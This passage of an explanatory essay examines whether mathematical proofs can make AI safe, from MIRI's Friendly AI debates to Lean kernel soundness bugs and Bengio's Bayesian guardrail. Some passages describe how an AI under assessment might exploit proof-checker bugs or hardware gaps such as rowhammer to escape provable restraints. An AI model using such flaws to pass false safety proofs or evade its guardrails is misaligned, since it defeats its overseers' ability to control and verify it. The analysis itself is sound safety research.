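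Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found partial ways around this for agents that reason by logic alone. They left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any realistic AI must. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched the first basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. All this work is about idealised agents, and Yudkowsky called the 2013 paper very far from how a realistic AI would work.

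### An objection from cryptography

The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, feared that researchers would prove a design safe and then find a mistake in the proof or in its formal definition of "safety". He observed that both kinds of mistake still occur in cryptography after decades of research. He expected a proof of Friendliness to be more error-prone, and nobody would have decades to refine the methods.

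A reader asked Dai why he had compared such a proof with cryptographic proofs, since proofs that algorithms are correct seem to fail less often. Dai guessed that they fail less often because people can test an algorithm, and so seldom try to prove a false claim about one, and because "correct" is easier to define than "secure". He thought that Friendliness would be even harder to test and define than security.

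Dai's comment became better known when Karnofsky (2012) quoted it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built an AI vastly more intelligent than people and had a formal argument that the AI's utility function, the mathematical statement of what it tries to achieve, was Friendly. In this scenario, the institute believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Karnofsky put the probability of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent if the institute then activated the AI and let it reshape the world.

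He thought Dai had understated the danger. The formal definition might fail to express the values the programmers had in mind, or it might express them perfectly and the values might be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Even if the utility function were safe, the AI's picture of the world might be wrong, and the mistake might stay hidden until the AI had changed its surroundings a great deal.

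The formula of Ord and colleagues implies that if a sound argument would rule out catastrophe, the risk cannot exceed the chance that the argument is flawed. A risk above 90 percent therefore requires a more than 90 percent chance of a flaw, which is far above even Boas's guess that half of new proofs are wrong. A hundred expert reviewers should also make a slip in the steps unlikely. If the steps were certain to be correct, the chance that the theory and the model are both adequate would have to be less than 10 percent, for example less than 32 percent for each.

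Karnofsky's reasons concern the theory and the model. He believed that designing a Friendly utility function was probably beyond even the best team, and that complex plans usually fail when nobody can correct them along the way. He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. The figure is his judgement about one scenario, in which people stake everything on an untested theory, not an estimate of how often proofs fail or of the risk from AI in general.

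Karnofsky also noted that, by the institute's own arguments, even a small error would probably lead to catastrophe. That puts P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, close to 1, so the corrected risk is about as large as the chance of a flaw.

His alternative, a "tool" AI, would lower P(X|¬A). The tool would work out which action scores best under a utility function and display that action without carrying it out, much as Google Maps suggests a route. People could then test the function before giving it to an AI that acts on its own.

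Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed that even the most dedicated team could get Friendliness wrong, but replied that trying less hard would almost certainly produce an unfriendly AI. If he is right, a careful attempt with a 90 percent chance of failure is still better than a careless one. His reply does not address the options of building a tool first or not building the AI at all.

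### MIRI's two doubts

In October 2013 Muehlhauser set out MIRI's view of proof in the post that reprints Yudkowsky's message. Most of his evidence came from cryptography, where a system counts as "provably secure" if someone has stated its security requirements formally and proved that it meets them.

One of his examples was an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The user picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. To encrypt a message, the sender turns it into a number, squares it, divides by n and transmits the remainder. The user can recover the message using the secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone else who could reliably do so could also factor n, that is, find the primes. Factoring large numbers is very hard as far as anyone knows, but nobody has proved that it must be. The proof therefore shows only that breaking the scheme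 is as hard as factoring n.

Soon afterwards Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, pointed out a different weakness. If an attacker can trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice, the whole scheme becomes much easier to break. A small example shows why. Let n be 77, with the secret primes 7 and 11:

1. The attacker picks the number 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the user the remainder after division by 77, which is 23.
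2. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave the remainder 23: they are 10, 32, 45 and 67. The user cannot tell which one the attacker started from, and returns, say, 45.
3. The attacker subtracts 10 from 45 and gets 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes.

If the user had returned 10 or 67, the attacker would have learned nothing and could have tried again with another number. The attack uses the same mathematics as Rabin's proof, which showed that anyone who can decrypt can factor, and the user can decrypt. The proof was valid, but its definition of security did not account for an attacker who could get the user to decrypt a number.

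MIRI's post gives more examples. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA by studying the error messages returned after failed attacks. Other attackers have measured a computer's power consumption or the radiation it gives off, which security proofs usually ignore.

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Muehlhauser recounts that in 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues presented a new kind of digital signature, called OMS, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed.

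Muehlhauser concluded that even when a system is described as provably secure, safe or Friendly, we can never be completely certain that the formal specification captures everything we care about or that a complex proof has no errors. He expected the specification problem to be much worse for Friendliness than for security, because specifying what is good for people involves a lot of philosophy, which he said humans are notoriously bad at.

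In Ord and colleagues' terms, the doubt about the specification is mainly about the model, and the doubt about the proof is mainly about the calculations. The theory can also be wrong, as Karnofsky's worry about the values themselves suggests.

| Part of the argument | Failure in cryptography | Failure for a Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Factoring turns out to be easy | The values that the designers intend are themselves harmful |
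| Model | The definition of security leaves out something an attacker can do | The specification does not express those values, or the description of the AI and its surroundings is wrong |
| Calculation | The proof contains an error, as with OMS | The proof that a rewrite preserves the goals contains an error |

Machine checking helps with the last row, although mistakes have turned up even in verified software. It does nothing for the other two rows.

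MIRI summed up its message about Friendly AI as "If we prove it correct, it might work" and "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The first claim is modest and fits the two doubts. The second is much stronger, because it treats failure without a proof as certain. The cryptographic cases don't support it, since they show that proofs can fail but don't show how often unproved systems succeed. Support for it has to come from Yudkowsky's argument about failures that add up over many rewrites, which applies only to an AI that keeps rewriting itself.

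Muehlhauser added that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people often misunderstood it, and that he had not found Yudkowsky using it. A year later he appended several passages that a reader had sent him. In October 2008 Yudkowsky wrote of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he meant. That December he described an AI capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and called this the only way he could see to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI. The second passage is about an AI rewriting itself, which is consistent with his 2005 message. The first could easily mislead a reader who saw it alone.

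### Provable safety as the only path

A stronger claim came ten years later from outside MIRI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Tegmark and Bostrom had earlier found the gap in the safety argument for RHIC.

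They proposed surrounding an AI with machines that would do nothing without a proof of safety, rather than proving that the AI's goals are good. Each program would come with a proof that it meets a specification, and computer chips would run only programs with such proofs. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would also require proofs. An untrusted AI could still do useful work under this arrangement, because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. One existing proof checker has only 300 lines of code.

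Tegmark and Omohundro's central claim is that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what is provably impossible". This is true of a mathematical object, but it holds for a physical machine only if the mathematics describes that machine correctly. They went further and made the clearest claim to certainty in the dispute, writing that their hardware would obey its rules because breaking them would be provably physically impossible.

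They also argued that only a proof would be enough. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the axioms. So they reasoned that if there is no proof that a computer is safe, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find it.

This argument works for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, since in principle one could check every state the machine can reach. If the axioms are less complete and no proof exists, that shows only that some machine fitting the description is unsafe. The real machine may still be safe. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that none exists. A memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, so a proof may exist but be far too long to write down unless someone finds a shortcut.

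Tegmark and Omohundro listed the gap between a mathematical model and the physical device it represents among their open problems. Engineers would have to limit the errors this gap causes, detect tampering reliably, and have sensors they can trust. Until they can do this, the guarantee applies only to the model. Tegmark asked for less in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he said that AGI should be illegal without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. A quantitative bound can allow some remaining risk, just as guaranteed safe AI, a related research programme, allows for probabilities.

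### Is this the machine in the proof?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) replied that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His example was the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software had no bugs that would make it fail. This did not guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that its computer would not short-circuit. Historically, about half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 percent to 40.

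The threats that people fear most are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, especially simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. He expected AI to help with finding proofs but much less with modelling, at least until it was so powerful that the help would come too late.

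He also asked how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. A proof about a DNA synthesiser might be flawless, but the actual device could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and the buyer would have to take it apart to find out. Someone who uses an AI over the internet cannot inspect the machine.

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusion. He replied that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that every branch of engineering has its own models and rules for safe design. Engineers also don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He reported that experts expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. AI has since passed that level, which makes errors in a proof's steps less likely but doesn't make the model the proof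 relies on any more accurate.

Other readers doubted that known physics would be enough, because engineers rarely derive a material's behaviour from the laws of particles. They measure it and use approximations that vary by application. Another reader thought it realistic to prove that a program meets its specification, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server. To prove that as well, the specification would have to list every way the program might harm the rest of the world.

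One critic of Dickson's post called it uncharitable, because the proposals covered narrower questions than whether any given DNA is harmless. Omohundro later explained that he and Tegmark had meant for a biosafety board to approve a list of sequences. The proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is far more realistic to prove, but the board now makes the hardest judgement, so the chance of a flaw has to include the chance that the board approves a dangerous sequence.

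That exchange followed a talk by the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He said that he liked formal verification and wanted it among a range of methods, but that many papers "substantially over-claim". Omohundro answered that verification does not suddenly make safety easy, but that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. This is close to MIRI's slogan of 2013, and it makes proof a necessary condition for safety, which is a weaker claim than saying that proof guarantees safety.

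### A proof and a real memory chip

Yudkowsky has since explicitly rejected the demand for proof. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like present methods. The book's online supplement has a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, where they answer "No."

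Yudkowsky and Soares think that a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the real world works. Their example is the rowhammer attack on computer memory. Someone might prove, from the circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors, that a program cannot change memory cell 2. An attacker's program can still change it without writing to it, by rapidly changing cells 1 and 3 on either side and so disturbing cell 2 electrically.

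Even if every step of such a proof is correct and has been checked by a computer, its conclusion can be false because the proof wrongly assumes that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. All of the risk then comes from the chance that the model of the chip is inadequate.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that requiring proof would probably not be worthwhile even if engineers could provide it, and that society should take justified risks. They object to building superintelligence now because they expect it to go wrong by default, and they compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff rather than one with faulty seatbelts. Their position can be reconciled with the older view that an unproved AI "definitely won't work" if the older view is about proofs that a program preserves its goals and the newer one is about proofs of what an AI will do in the world.

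Rowhammer also shows why a flawed proof is more dangerous when something intelligent is working against it. In ordinary use, a program would seldom access the cells on either side of another fast enough to disturb it, so a false assumption about memory might do no harm for years, but an attacker looks for that pattern. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs because they expect a powerful AI to find any weakness in its restraints. If they are right, it would also find where the real hardware differs from the hardware assumed in the proof, and P(X|¬A) would be much higher than for a machine that only has to withstand accidents.

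## What can still be wrong after a computer has checked the proof?

Real hardware is one of several places where a proof can fail after a computer has approved every step. The checking program may have a bug, the formal statement may not match what its author meant, or the proof may start from a false assumption. There are examples of each of these failures, several from 2026.

### How a small kernel checks a proof

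Anyone who wants a computer to check a proof writes it in the formal language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and a program keeps adding 2 to it. The proof that the counter is always even has three steps:

1. Zero is even.
2. Adding 2 to an even number gives another even number.
3. A property that holds at the start, and that every addition preserves, always holds. The counter is therefore always even.

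A part of the proof assistant called the kernel checks each step against a short list of permitted rules. Step 3 uses the rule of induction, and the kernel accepts it only if steps 1 and 2 supply what the rule requires. Without step 1, the kernel would rightly reject the proof, since a counter that starts at 1 and grows by 2 is never even.

Robin Milner devised this arrangement in the 1970s for a proof assistant called Edinburgh LCF. Only the kernel can accept something as a theorem. The rest of the proof assistant, which helps people find proofs, can be huge and full of bugs, since any faulty proof it produces still has to pass the kernel's check. A proof written by an AI has to pass the same check.

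A proof checker applies the same rules to every step, so it almost eliminates the errors in individual steps that a tired referee might overlook in a long proof. The remaining doubt is about the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to be right for the check to count. For a verified program, this includes the checker, the formal specification, the operating system and the hardware.

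*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, are research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several computers. The team read the code and ran the systems while a test program duplicated network messages and caused disk errors. In more than eight months of searching, they found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are the rules the computers follow to keep their copies consistent.

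The team also read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems of the same kind, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts are not directly comparable. But each of the four had at least one protocol bug, which suggests that the proofs prevented the errors they covered.

### Bugs in the checker

Three of the 16 bugs were in the verification tools. The worst of these affected IronFleet. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, another tool read only the first part of its output, which listed no errors, and reported success. The tool would then have approved any program. A separate packaging mistake, which combined incompatible libraries, caused this kind of crash. Fonseca and colleagues point out that none of the serious bugs was in the core that reasons about proofs.

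The checker's core can also have soundness bugs, which let it accept a false theorem. In the worst case it accepts a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Nearly every major proof assistant has had a soundness bug. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, admits in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and that another could turn up tomorrow.

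Several bugs turned up in Lean in the summer of 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, one of the best-known problems in mathematics, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.

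Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, also accepted the false proof. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying a name there. The false proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that nanoda would accept in the part that Lean didn't check. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and only the version from before the fix accepted the proof. The Lean developers fixed their own bug within an hour of a report on 28 July.

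The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could even defeat comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five affected comparator.

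A proof can also rely on more than the kernel. Lean has an option to settle a claim by running compiled code, which requires users to trust the compiler and its libraries too. The security firm Trail of Bits used a bug in a function that cuts up text to get a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem past Lean (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The theorem is true, but users would still want the checker to reject an invalid proof of it.

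These bugs hardly matter for honest authors. Someone could trigger the Collatz bug only by sending a definition straight to Lean's kernel, because the part of Lean that people normally use would have caught the problem. Paulson wrote in an older mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others that he had never seen soundness bugs spoil work, but had often seen unrealistic models do so.

His experience is less reassuring if an AI writes the proof. An AI that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a bug that no honest mathematician would trigger. One Lean developer suggested that the nanoda bug and the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel were found so close together because strong models had become available. If the AI is also the system being assessed for safety, it may have a reason to look for such bugs.

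Researchers are trying to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) rewrote Lean's checker in Lean and proved parts of it correct, which revealed one soundness bug. But the rewritten checker also had the Collatz bug, because its developers had copied the faulty part from the original.

### Statements that say something else

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people wanted. Lean, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero. If an engineer defines a system's accident rate as accidents divided by hours of operation, Lean will accept a proof that the rate is zero for a system that has never run. The proof is valid but provides no evidence that the system is safe.

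Two of the 16 bugs in the verified systems were of this kind. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, even though networks sometimes deliver a message twice. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable its protection against duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. In a bank, such a program might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the required property differently.

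The original IronFleet program filtered out duplicates, so the gap in its specification had no effect. A verified component fails only if the program has a bug and the specification or checker has a matching gap.

The IronFleet experiment also suggests testing a specification by damaging the program on purpose and checking whether verification still succeeds. The team automated this with a tool that makes random changes to the code. On average, the tool took between 18 and 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to produce a version that disabled the protection against duplicates and still passed verification. This method can reveal a missing requirement only if the program already happens to meet it, because otherwise the code contains no protection to damage.

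AI now translates much of the mathematics that people want to check. In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had published with Lean code. He reports, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, without restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean code matches only a corollary.

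This is 13 percent of the theorems, which is how often a reader would go wrong by taking "comes with a Lean proof" to mean that Lean has checked the headline result. It is not a rate of mistranslation, because OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression was that some of the published work was unfinished. The 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* give a better indication of that rate. AI found mistakes in 11 of their formal statements, which experts had already reviewed.

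Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the easier one, somebody has already translated the theorem correctly into Lean, and the AI may use any proof that Lean accepts. In the harder one, the AI must faithfully translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments. An AI rewarded for code that compiles can succeed at the first task by quietly changing the argument. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof.

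For safety, the easier task is usually enough, but the theorem itself still needs a correct translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in every case. This result rules out a translator that is correct on every text, but it doesn't establish how often a good one fails on a short specification that several people have read.

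### An assumption that turned out to be false

Many theorems in computer science have the form "if H is true, then C is true", where H is an unproved assumption. For 27 years, one of the most important of these assumptions was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

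Experts had good reasons to rely on such assumptions. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in the strong version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. The ordinary version is a weaker claim, so it is safer to assume.

Both versions are false. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent is n times a factor that shrinks extremely slowly towards zero as n grows. OpenAI published the algorithm with a Lean proof, and Anthropic followed with its own paper.

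Fortnow explains the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One theorem is about cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all connected to each other. If the hypothesis is true, the theorem implies that no method of finding a clique of a given size is much better than trying every group of that size. The proof is still valid, and a kernel would still accept it. But the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe that finding cliques is hard, although Fortnow points out that it may be.

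The practical effect is also much smaller than the theoretical one. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm simply tries every possibility unless a formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm would therefore make it no easier to attack a system whose safety depended on 3-SAT being slow to solve, but the system's designers would have lost their proof that no faster method exists.

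Szeider also read the formal statement to judge whether it expresses the intended result, which Lean cannot do. He found that it does, though with a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper gives.

A safety proof may depend on an unproved assumption that gets little attention. Suppose engineers prove that an AI cannot forge the log of its own actions, provided that a certain encryption scheme is unbreakable. The proof checker can list that assumption, but deciding whether it is true takes human judgment or further research.

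### A machine that does not match its description

The other 11 bugs in the verified systems were in the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. This code is usually only a few hundred lines long, but the proofs relied on assumptions about it that were wrong:

- Verdi's developers assumed that a request from a user would always arrive in one piece. When only part of it arrived, the server crashed.
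- Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but the servers sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data.
- Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed data.

Nine of the 11 could make servers crash or hang, which keeping several copies is supposed to prevent. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs of this kind in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts. They also built tests for the connecting code, the specifications and the tools. These tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs, so most of the false assumptions were easy to find once somebody tested them.

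Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, provide similar evidence. Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers by generating random programs and looking for crashes and wrong results. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the tests found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. CompCert's bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. Yang and colleagues concluded that verification reduces bugs but does not replace testing.

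The developers of seL4, a verified operating system core, openly list the assumptions behind their original proof: the hardware works as specified, a small amount of hand-written low-level code is correct, and the system has started up properly. The rowhammer attack violates the hardware assumption. Other engineers can use a list like this to decide what to test.

### Which error matters most?

The chance that at least one of these errors undermines a proof depends on what the proof is about. The illustrative probabilities below are for two cases, a proof about a small program that sorts a list of numbers and a proof that an AI acting in the open world will not cause serious harm. They rest on judgement, guided by evidence where there is any.

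| Source of error | Sorting program | AI in the open world |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the checker | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong formal statement | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10 |
| False mathematical assumption | 1 in a million | 1 in 20 |
| Machine or surroundings differ from their description | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| At least one of these | About 1 in 900 | About 2 in 3 |

For the sorting program, the most likely flaw is in the specification, the statement being proved. A careless author might require only that the output be in order, which a program could satisfy by returning an empty list. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. It is short enough for several people to read carefully, so a mistake in it is unlikely, but that possibility still accounts for about nine tenths of the total chance of error. The other risks are smaller because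 the program needs only standard mathematics and has little contact with its surroundings.

For the AI, the chance of a wrong statement starts from the 11 mistakes in 50 reviewed theorems, or 22 percent, and is somewhat higher because "serious harm" is harder to define than a mathematical concept. The checker's figure is a hundred times higher than for the sorting program, in case the proof comes from an AI that is good at finding bugs. The largest figure is for the description of the world, which would have to cover how people, companies and other computers respond to what the AI does. If the four errors are independent, the total is

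P(¬A) = 1 − (0.999 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

If the errors tend to occur together, the total is lower, but it cannot fall below one in two, the largest single entry.

A perfect checker would lower the AI's total by only about 0.03 percentage points. Halving the doubt about the description of the world would lower the total from 67 percent to 50 percent. Someone much more confident in that description might put its chance of being wrong at one in 20. The total would then be 37 percent, and most of it would come from the formal statement.

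## Can a computed bound on harm include its own chance of being wrong?

When an AI acts in the open world, much of the doubt about a safety proof is about how accurately the proof describes that world. Researchers can include this doubt in the description, so that the proof limits the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recommended this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, as part of a family of methods they called guaranteed safe AI. Their co-authors included Tegmark and Omohundro, who had argued a year earlier that proof is the only guaranteed way to control advanced AI.

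### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI comes with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

For a self-driving car, the world model might describe how the car brakes on wet roads and where pedestrians may step. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of hitting someone, and the verifier would have to prove that the car stays within that limit. A proof may also show that a violation is impossible in the model. If neither proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of the limit, as long as it approaches the correct value as computing power grows.

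Dalrymple and colleagues wanted guarantees because tests depend on strong assumptions. They reasoned that a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, though a car that averages one failure per million miles would complete that distance without a failure 37 percent of the time. The result may also stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. They compared AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade as their theoretical understanding improved.

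Dalrymple and colleagues ranked world models by how much safety they would provide. An opaque simulator learned from data ranks low, a causal model audited by experts ranks higher, and a model formally derived from the laws of physics ranks higher still. But even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of the cells the molecule enters.

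People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggested that the model list everything a person might do and the verifier show that the AI is safe in every case. This approach doesn't require estimating how likely each action is, but the list must be complete.

### Putting the doubt inside the model

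Critics may object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues replied that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In their example, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI is safe in the model for n steps. The AI is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

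For an error chance of one in a million per step and 100,000 steps, this gives

(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

so about 9.5 percent doubt remains. At one step per second, 100,000 steps take about 28 hours. After a year at that rate, the guaranteed probability of safety would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is no guarantee at all. To keep the doubt below 1 percent for a year, the error chance per step would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

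The formula counts every model error as a violation, which is pessimistic because many errors would do no harm. But it also assumes that the error chance ε is at most one in a million, and the argument for that figure may be flawed. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the model omits something important, in which case it guarantees nothing. The guaranteed probability of safety then falls to 0.98 × 0.905, or about 0.887, and the upper bound on the probability of a violation rises from 9.5 to 11.3 percent.

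An analyst could include this 2 percent in the model, but the enlarged model might be wrong too. Ord and colleagues point out more generally that no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself flawed. The analyst needs a figure from outside the model, such as how often similar models have proved inadequate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a guarantee needs a model that is accurate about everything the AI might do, not just the few things a harmful plan depends on. The AI's own model might also be unreadable to the people who have to check the guarantee.

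Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because people can test written assumptions, but it does not help with an effect that nobody has thought of.

### The most cautious plausible theory

A world model can also contain many rival theories. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and six others used such a model to design a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks those that seem too dangerous.

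They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote might overrule that person. But the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as that person's, so it is safe to act on the highest estimate.

Under this rule, a single absurd theory could block every action. The guardrail therefore uses only plausible theories:

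1. Each theory starts with a prior probability.
2. After each observation, the system multiplies a theory's probability by the probability that the theory gave to that observation. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new values are the posterior probabilities.
3. The system ranks the theories by posterior. It counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
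4. For each proposed action, the system finds the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory. It blocks the action if this exceeds a threshold C.

Suppose, for illustration, that four theories remain and the AI proposes an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

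With α at 0.05, theory 3 is plausible because 0.08 is more than 5 percent of 0.98, but theory 4 is not because 0.02 is less than 5 percent of 1. The estimate of harm is therefore 0.2. Averaging over all four theories would give only 0.035. With a threshold of 0.05, averaging would therefore allow an action that the cautious rule blocks. Lowering α to 0.01 would include theory 4 and raise the estimate to 0.9, while raising α to 0.5 would leave only theory 1 and lower the estimate to 0.001.

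The paper's main result is that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always remains plausible. When it does, the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every time.

The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability, a number that never rises on average as observations come in. Suppose a coin is fair, but a rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.9, and both theories start with a probability of 0.5. The number starts at 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. Heads would raise it to 2.8 and tails would lower it to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, these outcomes are equally likely, and the average is still 2.

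The paper compares this number to a stock price that gives buyers no expected profit. The price has at most a 1 percent chance of ever rising a hundredfold, because otherwise someone could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that point. In the same way, the probability assigned to the true theory has at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior value.

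The allowance δ covers the system's whole lifetime, whereas the doubt in (1 − ε)ⁿ grows with every step. But nobody can be sure that α is small enough, because that depends on the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. α may also have to be extremely small. Suppose the prior halves with each bit needed to write a theory down, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits. Its prior is then about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a δ of 0.01 requires an α below about 10⁻³⁰³. Very few theories would ever become implausible, and any theory that remained plausible could block an action.

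The paper also has a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. Once there is enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm gives an estimate at least as high as the true probability of harm. The result does not specify how much data is needed.

### An exploding slot machine

The team tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, a standard problem called a bandit. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's rewards vary randomly around an average equal to the number of paying features it has. The AI starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns from the rewards it receives.

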